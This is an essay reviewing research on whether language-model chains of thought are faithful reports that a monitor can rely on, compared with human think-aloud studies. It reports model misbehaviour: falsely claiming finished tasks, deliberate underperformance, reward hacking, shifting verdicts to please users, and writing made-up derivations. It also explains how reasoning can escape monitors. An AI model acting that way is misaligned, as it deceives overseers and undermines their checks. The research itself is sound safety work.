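Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to others. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied its effects on 325 people who gave their opinions on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their opinions to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them in a recorded discussion with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know.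 Participants also had five minutes to write down their thoughts about the issues, either before or after marking their opinions on a scale.

The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing the innocent would score 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity of thoughts written before giving an opinion | Complexity of thoughts written after giving an opinion |
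|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to justify their views to someone whose politics they didn't know considered more sides of an issue if they had not yet given an opinion. If they had already given one, expecting to justify it made them consider fewer sides, and they mostly wrote down reasons why they were right. People who knew the other person's politics, and wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, gave opinions closer to that person's. On a seven-point scale on which higher meant more liberal, the average was 4.80 for people who didn't expect to justify their views to anyone, about 5.5 for those expecting a liberal and about 4.4 for those expecting a conservative.

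The written thoughts changed too, even though the instructions had promised that these would be confidential and untraceable. Before giving an opinion, people who expected to face nobody wrote an average of 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those expecting a liberal wrote 0.49. Pressure on the public answer had apparently spread to the private notes, unless the participants simply didn't believe the promise. (One of Orne's participants remarked that "Psychologists always lie!")

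The notes may still have been accurate, since people preparing to meet a liberal may really have had fewer conservative thoughts. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for what people had written, the shift in opinions became smaller but did not disappear. The thoughts seem to account for part of the shift, but some of the audience's influence did not show up in the liberal and conservative thoughts that the researchers counted.

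In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reach a conclusion rather than which one.

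Later work is also mixed. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports that people rate themselves less flatteringly when they expect to defend their ratings, because they focus more on their weaknesses. In *Do the Right Thing*, by contrast, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

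### How close is any of this to training a model?

Ribeiro's use of tokens to reward children for saying "yes" most resembles training in which someone reads a model's reasoning and rewards or penalises particular content, because in both cases a false report can earn more than a true one. Bob and John couldn't learn from being rewarded for a false claim until they had made one, just as reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model has produced. But other children could tell Bob that false claims earned tokens, and he could then decide to copy them, whereas training updates a model's parameters without any such decision. A training run also involves far more repetition than the 36 or so questions that each child answered in the first rewarded phase.

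Critchfield and Perone's experiment is closer to outcome reward, since the students earned money for their choices and nothing for their reports. But they reported after choosing, so their reports could not help them earn money. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so rewarding the answer also acts on the chain of thought.

Greenspoon's "mmm-hmm" is a little like training a model to give responses that people prefer, because mild approval makes some wording more common. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests how rewarding final answers that please people might also affect reasoning that nobody grades. But its participants expected a conversation, and such changes may not last, whereas a model's parameters stay changed after training ends. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views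 and return to their own when the audience has gone.

Orne's participants changed their behaviour because of what they thought the situation required. A model might do something similar if its input suggests that someone is testing it, but it would be responding to cues, not showing an effect of reward on its reasoning text. None of the human experiments included a real equivalent of a length penalty. Critchfield and Perone's time limits come nearest, but they applied to the choice, not to the length of the report.

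None of these experiments paid adults to say particular things while thinking aloud, so we have to infer what would happen from yes-or-no answers, lists of words and written thoughts.

### A lifetime of social approval

A serious objection to contrasting trained models with unrewarded people is that parents, teachers and friends have approved and disapproved of what we say since we learned to talk. If think-aloud reports are valid despite this, selection by reward is not enough to make a model's reasoning untrustworthy.

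Social pressure is more diffuse than training pressure, because different audiences reward different things, whereas a training run applies the same scoring procedure to a great many attempts. But social pressure can still push in a consistent direction, since most audiences prefer a speaker who seems competent. In a Brazilian experiment published in 2006, children read words aloud and then reported whether they had read them correctly. When the experimenter was out of the room and the children had nothing to gain, they systematically reported their mistakes as correct. The researchers suspected that past punishment for errors was the cause. The children's reports became more accurate when the experimenter was present or rewarded accuracy, which suggests that they could often tell when they had misread a word.

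People have rarely been praised or graded for saying "carry the 2" under their breath, and social approval has mostly acted on other kinds of speech. But habits carry over between situations, including the habit of showing one's working, which the warm-up tasks are meant to suspend. The half-sentences and "um"s in a typical protocol suggest that the procedure gets people to drop the polished form that school rewards, but they are weaker evidence that people have stopped censoring the content.

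The reply I find most convincing is that people's think-aloud reports matched their moves and the possible routes to a solution, whatever social approval had done to their speech. But researchers mostly checked this with sums, puzzles and gambles, where people had almost nothing to lose by reporting truthfully. The checks are much weaker evidence of how people would report cheating or a wish to mislead someone, which are among the most important things for a monitor to find in a model's reasoning. Because this reply bases trust on the checks rather than on the absence of reward, a model's history of reward would not by itself be a reason to reject reasoning that passed equally good checks.

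Much social pressure also favours accuracy. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that a community teaches children to report things by rewarding the right words in many situations and in many ways, so that the words come to depend on the facts and not on one reward. He also described how this can go wrong when a kind adult gives a coin to a child who says they have lost one. The child may then say the same thing when they have lost nothing. Other people can correct such reports if they can look for the coin or watch which toys a child picks up, but they can rarely check what the child was thinking.

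Step 2 of the argument against carrying trust over to models therefore needs changing, because all human speech is selected to some degree for its effects. The evidence better supports the narrower condition that nobody was rewarding particular content regardless of whether it was true. Whether a model's reasoning meets this condition depends on the training signal, particularly on whether an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer could have earned more reward than an accurate one.

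## Is a chain of thought a report at all?

A chain of thought can misreport a model's reasoning only if it is a report of that reasoning. There is little doubt that think-aloud speech reports a person's reasoning, because it follows thinking that is going on anyway. The person who multiplied 36 by 24 aloud would probably have reached 864 silently too. A model, however, computes each new token from an input that includes the tokens it has already written, so once it has written "36 × 4 = 144", it can use the 144 when it adds up the total.

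On hard problems, models do worse without a chain of thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models three such tasks: diagnosing thyroid conditions, choosing among 48 illnesses after reading a patient interview, and guessing an Olympic athlete's sport from details such as height and weight. The researchers either let the model reason first or made it answer at once by starting its response with "The final answer is:". Models were right much more often on all three tasks when they could reason first.

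### Working on paper

A closer human parallel is doing a sum on paper. The written figures help the person get the answer, and someone else can read them later to see what was done. Many people would be less accurate without the paper, but that wouldn't show that the figures misrepresented the sum. A chain of thought is likewise primarily a working text, and it serves as a report only if the working happens to be readable and accurate.

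This reverses the meaning of the silent-control test. Doing equally well in silence is a good sign with people, but when a model does equally well without its chain of thought, there is reason to worry that it already had the answer and the written steps contributed nothing. If the model does worse, that shows it was using the text, but not that the text accurately describes what it did. On a hard problem, researchers can't compare a model's written reasoning with a silent version, because the model can't do that reasoning silently.

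Researchers can also edit the text and let the model carry on, which psychologists cannot do to a person in mid-thought. Suppose a researcher changes "36 × 4 = 144" to "36 × 4 = 154" in the invented example. If the model then gives 874, it was relying on the written number. If it still gives 864, it may have corrected the error without comment, or it may never have needed the line. Korbak and colleagues suggest using such edits to measure how much a chain of thought affects the answer. If the answer rarely changed, they would take that as a sign that the text is more of a performance.

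Text that is useful to a model may be hard for a person to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people read raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as well as summaries, explanations and step-by-step solutions that a program had generated. They rated the raw reasoning 3.46 on whether they could follow each step without confusion, and rated every alternative at least 4.28. They also found the raw reasoning more demanding and frustrating to read. These ratings measure how clear the text seemed, and a clear summary could still misdescribe what the model did. But they suggest that a developer who makes reasoning easier to read may be replacing the model's working with something else.

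### Why the working might be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a chain of thought will reveal something about how a model reached its answer. Models need to write their reasoning down when a task is hard enough, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

The first reason comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. When it works on later tokens, it can use what it computed for earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can reach a lower layer only through the tokens the model has written. This limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence without writing anything. To perform more, it has to use the chain of thought as working memory.

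This argument shows only that some information must pass through the text. People might not be able to read it, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default, because models learn from human writing in pretraining and keep using words in much the same way. But they concede that a chain of thought might contain only innocent reasoning on a hard task while the incriminating part stays hidden. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning. Planning to steal the model's own parameters probably does, but an agent with enough authority could do great damage in a single careless action.

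Training can more easily remove the second reason, the tendency to write things down. A model that doesn't need to write a step loses nothing by leaving it out, so a small incentive may be enough. Korbak and colleagues mention two such incentives, a penalty on length and the model's awareness that somebody is monitoring its reasoning. The need to write is more robust, because no reward can make a model perform a computation internally if its network isn't capable of it. But that need depends on what the network can compute internally, and developers keep building more capable networks.

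### Is the text an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used the technique also presented it as a way of interpreting models. In their view, a faithful chain of thought must be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. Its steps must affect the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the result. It must also disclose all the relevant causes, though not every detail of the computation.

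They collect cases in which models fall short. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, models saw worked examples before each question, and the correct option was always in the same position in those examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another case, a model miscalculated a triangle's longest side as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with separate features that did more of the calculation, but when researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described a different method.

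Human think-aloud reports would fail this standard too. If a person believes that 4 times 6 is 26 and says so, the report is valid even though the step is unsound. Valid protocols are also incomplete. The addition example is closer to the questions that Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered afterwards than to thinking aloud. Barez and colleagues make a good case that a chain of thought isn't an explanation, but their argument leaves open whether it could be the more modest kind of report that Ericsson and Simon defended.

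In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and made up some of the arithmetic. An analysis of the network's internal activity found that the written steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. Ericsson and Simon could defend incomplete reports only because what people did say was generally reliable. That defense does not cover this case, because the model left out the hint and also wrote down a calculation that had not produced the answer.

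### How the hint test works

The hint test measures how often a model's reasoning mentions a cue that affected its answer. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and researchers add a hint pointing to C. The numbers below are invented.

1. They ask the question 1,000 times without a hint and let the model reason each time. It chooses C 200 times.
2. They add "I think the answer is C" and ask another 1,000 times. Now the model chooses C 600 times.
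3. They assume that with the hint present, the model would still reach C for unrelated reasons at most 200 times. The hint must then have influenced at least 400 of the 600 answers, or 67%.
4. They read the reasoning behind those 600 answers and count how often the model treats the hint as a reason for choosing C. Suppose it does so 150 times, or 25%.
5. They divide 25% by 67%, which gives 0.375. A score below 1 means that the reasoning mentions the hint less often than the hint must have mattered.

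If *p*₁ is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it, the hint influenced at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the hinted answers. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate what share of disease cases are due to an exposure. Bürger and colleagues took the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2026).

Older versions of the test measure only how often the model's reasoning mentions using the hint. Barez and colleagues give rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These low rates are similar to those in Maier's two-cord experiment. But Maier questioned people afterwards, while the models wrote their reasoning before they answered, so the similarity doesn't show that models and people are equally candid.

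The test can't tell us which 400 of the 600 answers the hint affected, so nobody can use it to show that a particular chain of thought is unfaithful. The true number may also be higher than 400, since the hint could have influenced answers that the model would have given anyway. And a model that said every hint influenced its answer would get a perfect score. *Monitoring Monitorability* guards against this by also rewarding a monitor for recognizing cases where the cue had no influence, but Bürger and colleagues reply that such experiments rarely establish that a cue had none.

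A more basic problem is that a model can follow a hint without reasoning about it. In a hint test that Bürger and colleagues ran, Qwen-3 models chose the hinted answer much less often when they reasoned first. A low score on such a test shows that the model doesn't always mention what influenced it, but is weak evidence about tasks on which the model has to write its reasoning down.

### Does necessary reasoning have to be visible?

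Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the bad results. In their view, when a model doesn't need its chain of thought, the text may be a rationalisation of an answer the model has already computed. When it does need the text, a monitor should be able to see what the model is doing. Their experiments supported this. One experiment, as Bürger and colleagues recount, tested whether a model could hide that it was reasoning about a certain topic, and monitors caught it almost every time.

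Bürger and colleagues think "necessary" covers too many situations. A model may need to write in order to solve a problem without needing to write about the factor the monitor is checking for, so they distinguish four levels of necessity. In their definitions, a *forward pass* is one run through the network, which produces one token.

| Level | What it requires | Example: the effect of a patient's age on a diagnosis |
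|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The model may be able to answer without writing. | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once. |
| 1 | The model cannot reach the answer without writing. | The model must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass. |
| 2 | The model cannot process the factor separately from the written reasoning. | Age slightly biases many of the steps that lead to the diagnosis. |
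| 3.*m* | The model must devote at least *m* forward passes in a row mainly to the factor. | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies, over a run of *m* tokens. |

The researchers tested Level 1 on cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning, so that it could not be rationalising an answer it already had. They then deleted one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with and without the fact to measure how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis without it. Another language model judged whether the reasoning actively used the fact or only repeated it from the patient's record. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of that model's labels.

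In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. A record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never cited either as a reason. The researchers found similar failures for sex and age in the task with 48 illnesses. Results for two other facts, a family history of anaemia and an athlete's host city, were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

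Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the model's answer only at the very end, after the reasoning was written. They took reasoning that the model had produced without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which it had settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, held the reasoning and its internal state fixed, and made the model answer from that point. If the patient's sex acted only at the end, it should have had its full effect. It had about 7% of that effect, and the figure for "query on thyroxine" was about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

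This result is compatible with that of Emmons and colleagues. It is hard for a model to keep a topic out of its text when it has to think about that topic for many tokens in a row, whereas a patient's sex can repeatedly influence the choice of the next step without the model ever discussing it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that Emmons and colleagues were testing Level 3.*m*, and they predict that reasoning becomes monitorable there once *m* is large enough. They have not tested this prediction, and it has exceptions. A model might write unrelated words while it works on the topic, or training might have pushed it to hide what it is doing.

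The experiments covered harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also rely on the assumption that good reasoning should mention anything with a sizeable effect on the answer. We might not hold people to this standard. A doctor may well diagnose men and women differently without noticing, and so wouldn't mention it while thinking aloud. Even so, the result means we can't assume that text the model needed also shows what influenced its answer, which would have made model reasoning easy to trust. A monitor is much more likely to catch a long plan to copy files in secret than a slight but steady bias.

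### Doing more without writing

The argument from necessity applies only to tasks beyond a model's no-CoT capability, meaning tasks it cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. This capability is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models, tested before their release, increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, Taylor and colleagues say that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

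Better pretraining seems to be a major cause. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats progress on this measure as the key to understanding progress in AI generally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning reason better without a chain of thought.

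This matters even if no training signal is ever applied to the reasoning text. Suppose a model can perform five dependent steps before it has to write something down, and a harmful plan takes twenty. The model must then write down intermediate results at least three times before it acts, and each time a monitor has a chance to notice. If better pretraining raises the limit from five steps to twenty, the model no longer has to write anything down, even though nobody has penalised it for revealing the plan or rewarded it for being brief. It may still write out the plan, but the monitor then relies on a tendency that training can easily remove.

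Changes in design can have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong author draganover, mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This would let a model perform more steps between written tokens, which Korbak and colleagues argue an ordinary transformer cannot do. OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

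Astra's test results are consistent with this. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's description of the model's testing, as recording a drop in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Neither observation shows how much of the drop is due to perplexity, design or later training.

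OpenAI also calls no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without a chain of thought may still write out its reasoning in full. OpenAI still concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, based on this proxy and another, how well models can control what their reasoning looks like. Draganover wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning, with length measured in human working time. Outsiders could then judge which tasks still require a model to write out its reasoning.

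### How much does it resemble human thinking?

If the link between the text and the answer is uncertain, one might try to settle it by comparing the text with what people say. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 192,212 pieces of model reasoning and 1,346 think-aloud transcripts. They used GPT-4.1 to mark each text for 28 "cognitive elements", which include checking a step, working backwards from a goal and judging one's own knowledge. The direct comparison with people used 30 problems, for which they also had 450 pieces of reasoning from 15 models.

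Every element that appeared in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' reasoning. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' reasoning. People more often commented on their own abilities and on the situation. For example, on a problem about a friend who is slow to answer messages, the person reasoned from their own feelings, while the model worked through the case as an outside observer. Li and colleagues caution that the human transcripts may understate what people do, because people leave well-practised steps unsaid.

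People and models differed more when they got the answer wrong. The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) and are adjusted for length.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting steps in order | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Checking a step or conclusion | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

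When people reasoned incorrectly, their talk tended to become incoherent. Models' incorrect reasoning stayed orderly and highly coherent, although it contained much less checking. Fluency is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning in a model than in a person. The model's text may still be a valid report, since it could accurately record reasoning that was orderly but mistaken.

Other researchers have found that the hidden reasoning resembles human talk more than the finished answer does. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted steps with a scheme teachers use to classify kinds of thinking. Evaluation made up 18.8% of steps in the reasoning but 5.4% in the worked solutions the models then showed the user. The paper likens the reasoning to thinking aloud because it includes second thoughts and false starts. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine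 Thought?* (2025) also uses human thinking to classify what models write, but warns against treating the text as a simulation of human mental processes.

These comparisons use only the words, and a model pretrained on human text would produce human-looking reasoning whether or not that reasoning matched the model's computations. This undercuts the inference Ericsson and Simon drew from what people say unprompted when it is applied to a model, because imitation explains the model's words just as well.

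Length is a less obvious comparison, because models have not simply copied how long people take to think. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the number of tokens models wrote on arithmetic problems with the time people needed. Both rose with difficulty, whether the models were set to low, medium or high effort. People were significantly slower on sums that involved carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B, reproduced this pattern better than the smaller one.

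*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison for problems about finding the most plausible explanation. Longer problems take longer to read, and length correlated with people's response times at 0.669, so the researchers adjusted for it. The link between people's response times and the model's token counts was still highly significant after the adjustment for GPT-OSS-120B.

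A general habit of writing more on difficult-looking problems does not easily explain the result for carrying. The result suggests that the amount a model writes depends on the calculation it has to do, as we would expect if the text is part of its working. But a token count does not measure the content of the text. Replacing every line with nonsense of the same length would leave the correlation with human response times unchanged. To find out whether a particular line matches the model's process, researchers still have to alter the line, or the facts behind it, and see whether the answer changes.

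## Does rewarding only the answer keep the reasoning informative?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but the update still changes the reasoning that came before it.

### How the reward reaches words that nobody graded

One widely used learning rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares several responses to the same question:

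1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. A scoring program gives each response a reward.
3. The rule subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. Every token in the response gets that advantage as its weight, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the answer.
5. The update makes tokens with positive weights more likely and tokens with negative weights less likely.

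In symbols, a response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

and the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ *A*ᵢ Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*z*ᵢₜ)

Here *π*(*z*ᵢₜ) is the probability the model gives to token *t* of response *i*, given the question and the tokens before it. The gradient ∇ log *π* is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The advantage has the subscript *i* but not *t*, so it is the same for every token in a response. Developers usually add terms that keep each update small.

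Suppose a small model makes five attempts at 36 × 24 and only one ends with the correct answer, 864. The correct attempt gets a reward of +1 and the others get −1, so the average is −0.6. The correct attempt is 1.6 above the average and each wrong one is 0.4 below it. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts, is √((1.6² + 4 × 0.4²) / 4), or about 0.894. Dividing each difference from the average by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.6 / 0.894 = +1.79 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.4 / 0.894 = −0.45.

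*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same values for groups of five. If four of the five attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. If all five get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

If the correct attempt contains the phrase "Let me check", each of those words gets +1.79, whether or not any checking followed. If one of the wrong attempts correctly works out 36 × 4 = 144 and then makes a mistake in the final addition, its "144" gets the same −0.45 as the mistake.

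These accidents partly cancel out over many questions. We can roughly estimate how training affects a phrase by adding up the advantages of the responses that contain it. A phrase in all five attempts gets 1.79 − 4 × 0.45, which is about zero. A phrase in the correct attempt and two of the wrong ones gets 1.79 − 2 × 0.45 = +0.89. Training therefore favours text that appears more often in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same question.

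Such text may help the model succeed, or it may only be part of a style of writing that tends to accompany success. The rule treats both cases the same because its calculation doesn't depend on whether a sentence describes what the model did.

The human evidence supported trusting reports when nobody rewarded particular content regardless of its truth. An outcome reward meets that condition to the extent that nobody scores the content of the reasoning. The children in Ribeiro's study earned more by saying something false, whereas a model trained with an outcome reward usually gets the same reward whether its account of the process is true or false. However, this also means that an inaccurate account lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

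Grading each step would not close this gap. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which each reasoning step gets its own reward and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on. This could penalise the slip without penalising the 144, but a correct step that the model never used would still score well.

### Style that comes along with success

Zhu and colleagues show how much an answer-only reward can change the wording. They used three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can either think at length before answering or respond directly. They trained the models in the direct mode on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers.

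The largest model, with eight billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on competition problems, and its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" increased from 1.3 to 13.0 per response, although nobody had rewarded them. The same model's thinking mode produces about 120 to 130 of these phrases per response.

The researchers traced this shift to small differences between responses. Correct responses resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong responses to the same question. A single update with the real advantages moved the model's internal activity towards its thinking mode, but the movement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the advantages among the responses in each group. The slight association with correctness was apparently enough to change the model's whole style of writing.

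It is harder to say whether each "wait" marks a real reconsideration. In the trained model, Zhu and colleagues replaced the small part of the internal activity that best distinguishes the two modes with the corresponding activity from the original model. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, and reflective phrases from 13.0 to 3.9 per response. The phrases and the ability evidently belong to the same mode, but that mode could include both useful checking and phrases that do nothing.

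### Languages and odd words

An answer-only reward also gives a model no reason to write in a way that people can read. This is one explanation for R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese.

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward to the reward for a correct answer. The added reward was the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. According to the company's 2025 report on R1, the language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

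R1's reasoning is therefore not purely a product of rewarding answers, because its developers also shaped the form of the text. They did not reward it for being true, so a chain of thought in perfect English could earn the full language reward while misdescribing how the model reached its answer. Readability still matters for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that a faithful account in French is no use to a monitor that doesn't understand French.

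A model can also use words strangely while staying in one language. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes reasoning by o3 in which words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" appeared where their ordinary meanings made little sense. The words might have acquired new meanings during training, or they might be leftovers that did not make the answers worse.

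*Monitoring Monitorability* gives two reasons such drift could happen. Ordinary language is not the most compact way to store intermediate results, so a model under pressure to save space might develop something more efficient. Random noise in the training updates could also slowly change how a model uses words. The researchers propose judging odd wording by its effect on a monitor, which should make more mistakes if the wording hides information it needs.

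### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can fail by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. OpenAI's researchers combine the two in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of responses that break no rules and that it doesn't flag. For example, if 100 of a model's 1,000 responses break the rules, the monitor might flag 80 of those 100 and not flag 810 of the other 900. Its g-mean², the product of the two rates, would be 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

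A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a monitor can score below 0.25 and still do better than chance. For example, one that catches 10% of violations and never raises a false alarm scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

If violations became rarer but the monitor kept catching 80% of them and clearing 90% of innocent responses, its g-mean² would stay at 0.72, while its simple accuracy would change. Researchers can therefore use g-mean² to compare a model early and late in training even if it misbehaves more often at one point than at the other.

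For hint tests, researchers replace the true positive rate with the hint-test score and multiply it by the geometric mean of two true negative rates. One rate comes from responses where the model was given the hint but gave another answer, and the other from responses where it wasn't given the hint. In the invented example, the hint-test score was 0.375 if the monitor flags exactly the responses that cite the hint. If the true negative rates are 0.90 and 0.99, the final score is 0.375 × √(0.90 × 0.99), or about 0.35.

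### OpenAI's large training runs

*Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) provides the most direct evidence about leading models. It measured monitorability at successive stages of two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and of the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

Some of their tests change the prompt, as a hint test does, and check whether the monitor can identify the change's influence. Others check whether a monitor can recognise misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task that cannot be done honestly. A third kind uses problems with only a few known ways to reach the answer.

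One of the problems that can be solved in only a few ways concerns a muon, a short-lived particle that travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory before it decays. Its average lifetime is two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed of 500 million metres per second, which is faster than light. To get the right answer, a model almost certainly has to use relativity, for example by accounting for how time slows for a fast-moving particle. The monitor then checks whether the reasoning contains one of the known solutions. Psychologists used the same kind of task analysis to check think-aloud reports.

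In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed largely steady, apart from a noticeable drop in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. These changes mostly tracked how much reasoning the model wrote. During o3's training, scores also dropped on three of the simpler tests that change the prompt. The researchers attribute two of the drops to shorter reasoning. The third test checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, which o3 had almost stopped doing, so the score may have been mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released a filtering method intended to make such estimates more robust.

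OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes a similar argument to Korbak and colleagues for candid reasoning, comparing the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without punishment. It also warns that two runs are "only two datapoints" and that much larger runs might reduce monitorability. Rewarding the final answer could also affect the reasoning indirectly.

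The averages also hide some failures. OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test called Scruples, in which a model judges who is in the wrong in a real-life dispute and may shift its verdict to please the user. On another test, the tools needed for the task were broken, and some models falsely claimed to have finished it. Monitors often missed these claims. The researchers suspect that the models didn't need to reason to make them.

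Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), provides another small piece of evidence. It describes a training run in which the reward could not depend on the model's thoughts, which Google compared with a run in which the grader could see them. In the first run, the model mentioned reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend) at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is encouraging, though what the model left out could still have changed.

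OpenAI's later results are less settled on a related skill, CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A model with little of this skill would presumably find it hard to hide something deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training in two families of open-weight models. In November, it found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These findings may be compatible, since the effect could depend on the model and on what the training rewards, but they make it risky to assume that more reinforcement learning will keep models bad at disguising their reasoning.

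### A gift with conditions

OpenAI's runs combined many kinds of task, which makes it hard to tell what caused the early improvement. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) separated some of the possible causes. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. They trained different versions of each model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (meeting explicit requirements in the prompt), or a mixture.

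The researchers mostly used hint tests. The table gives their changes in g-mean², averaged over both models.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

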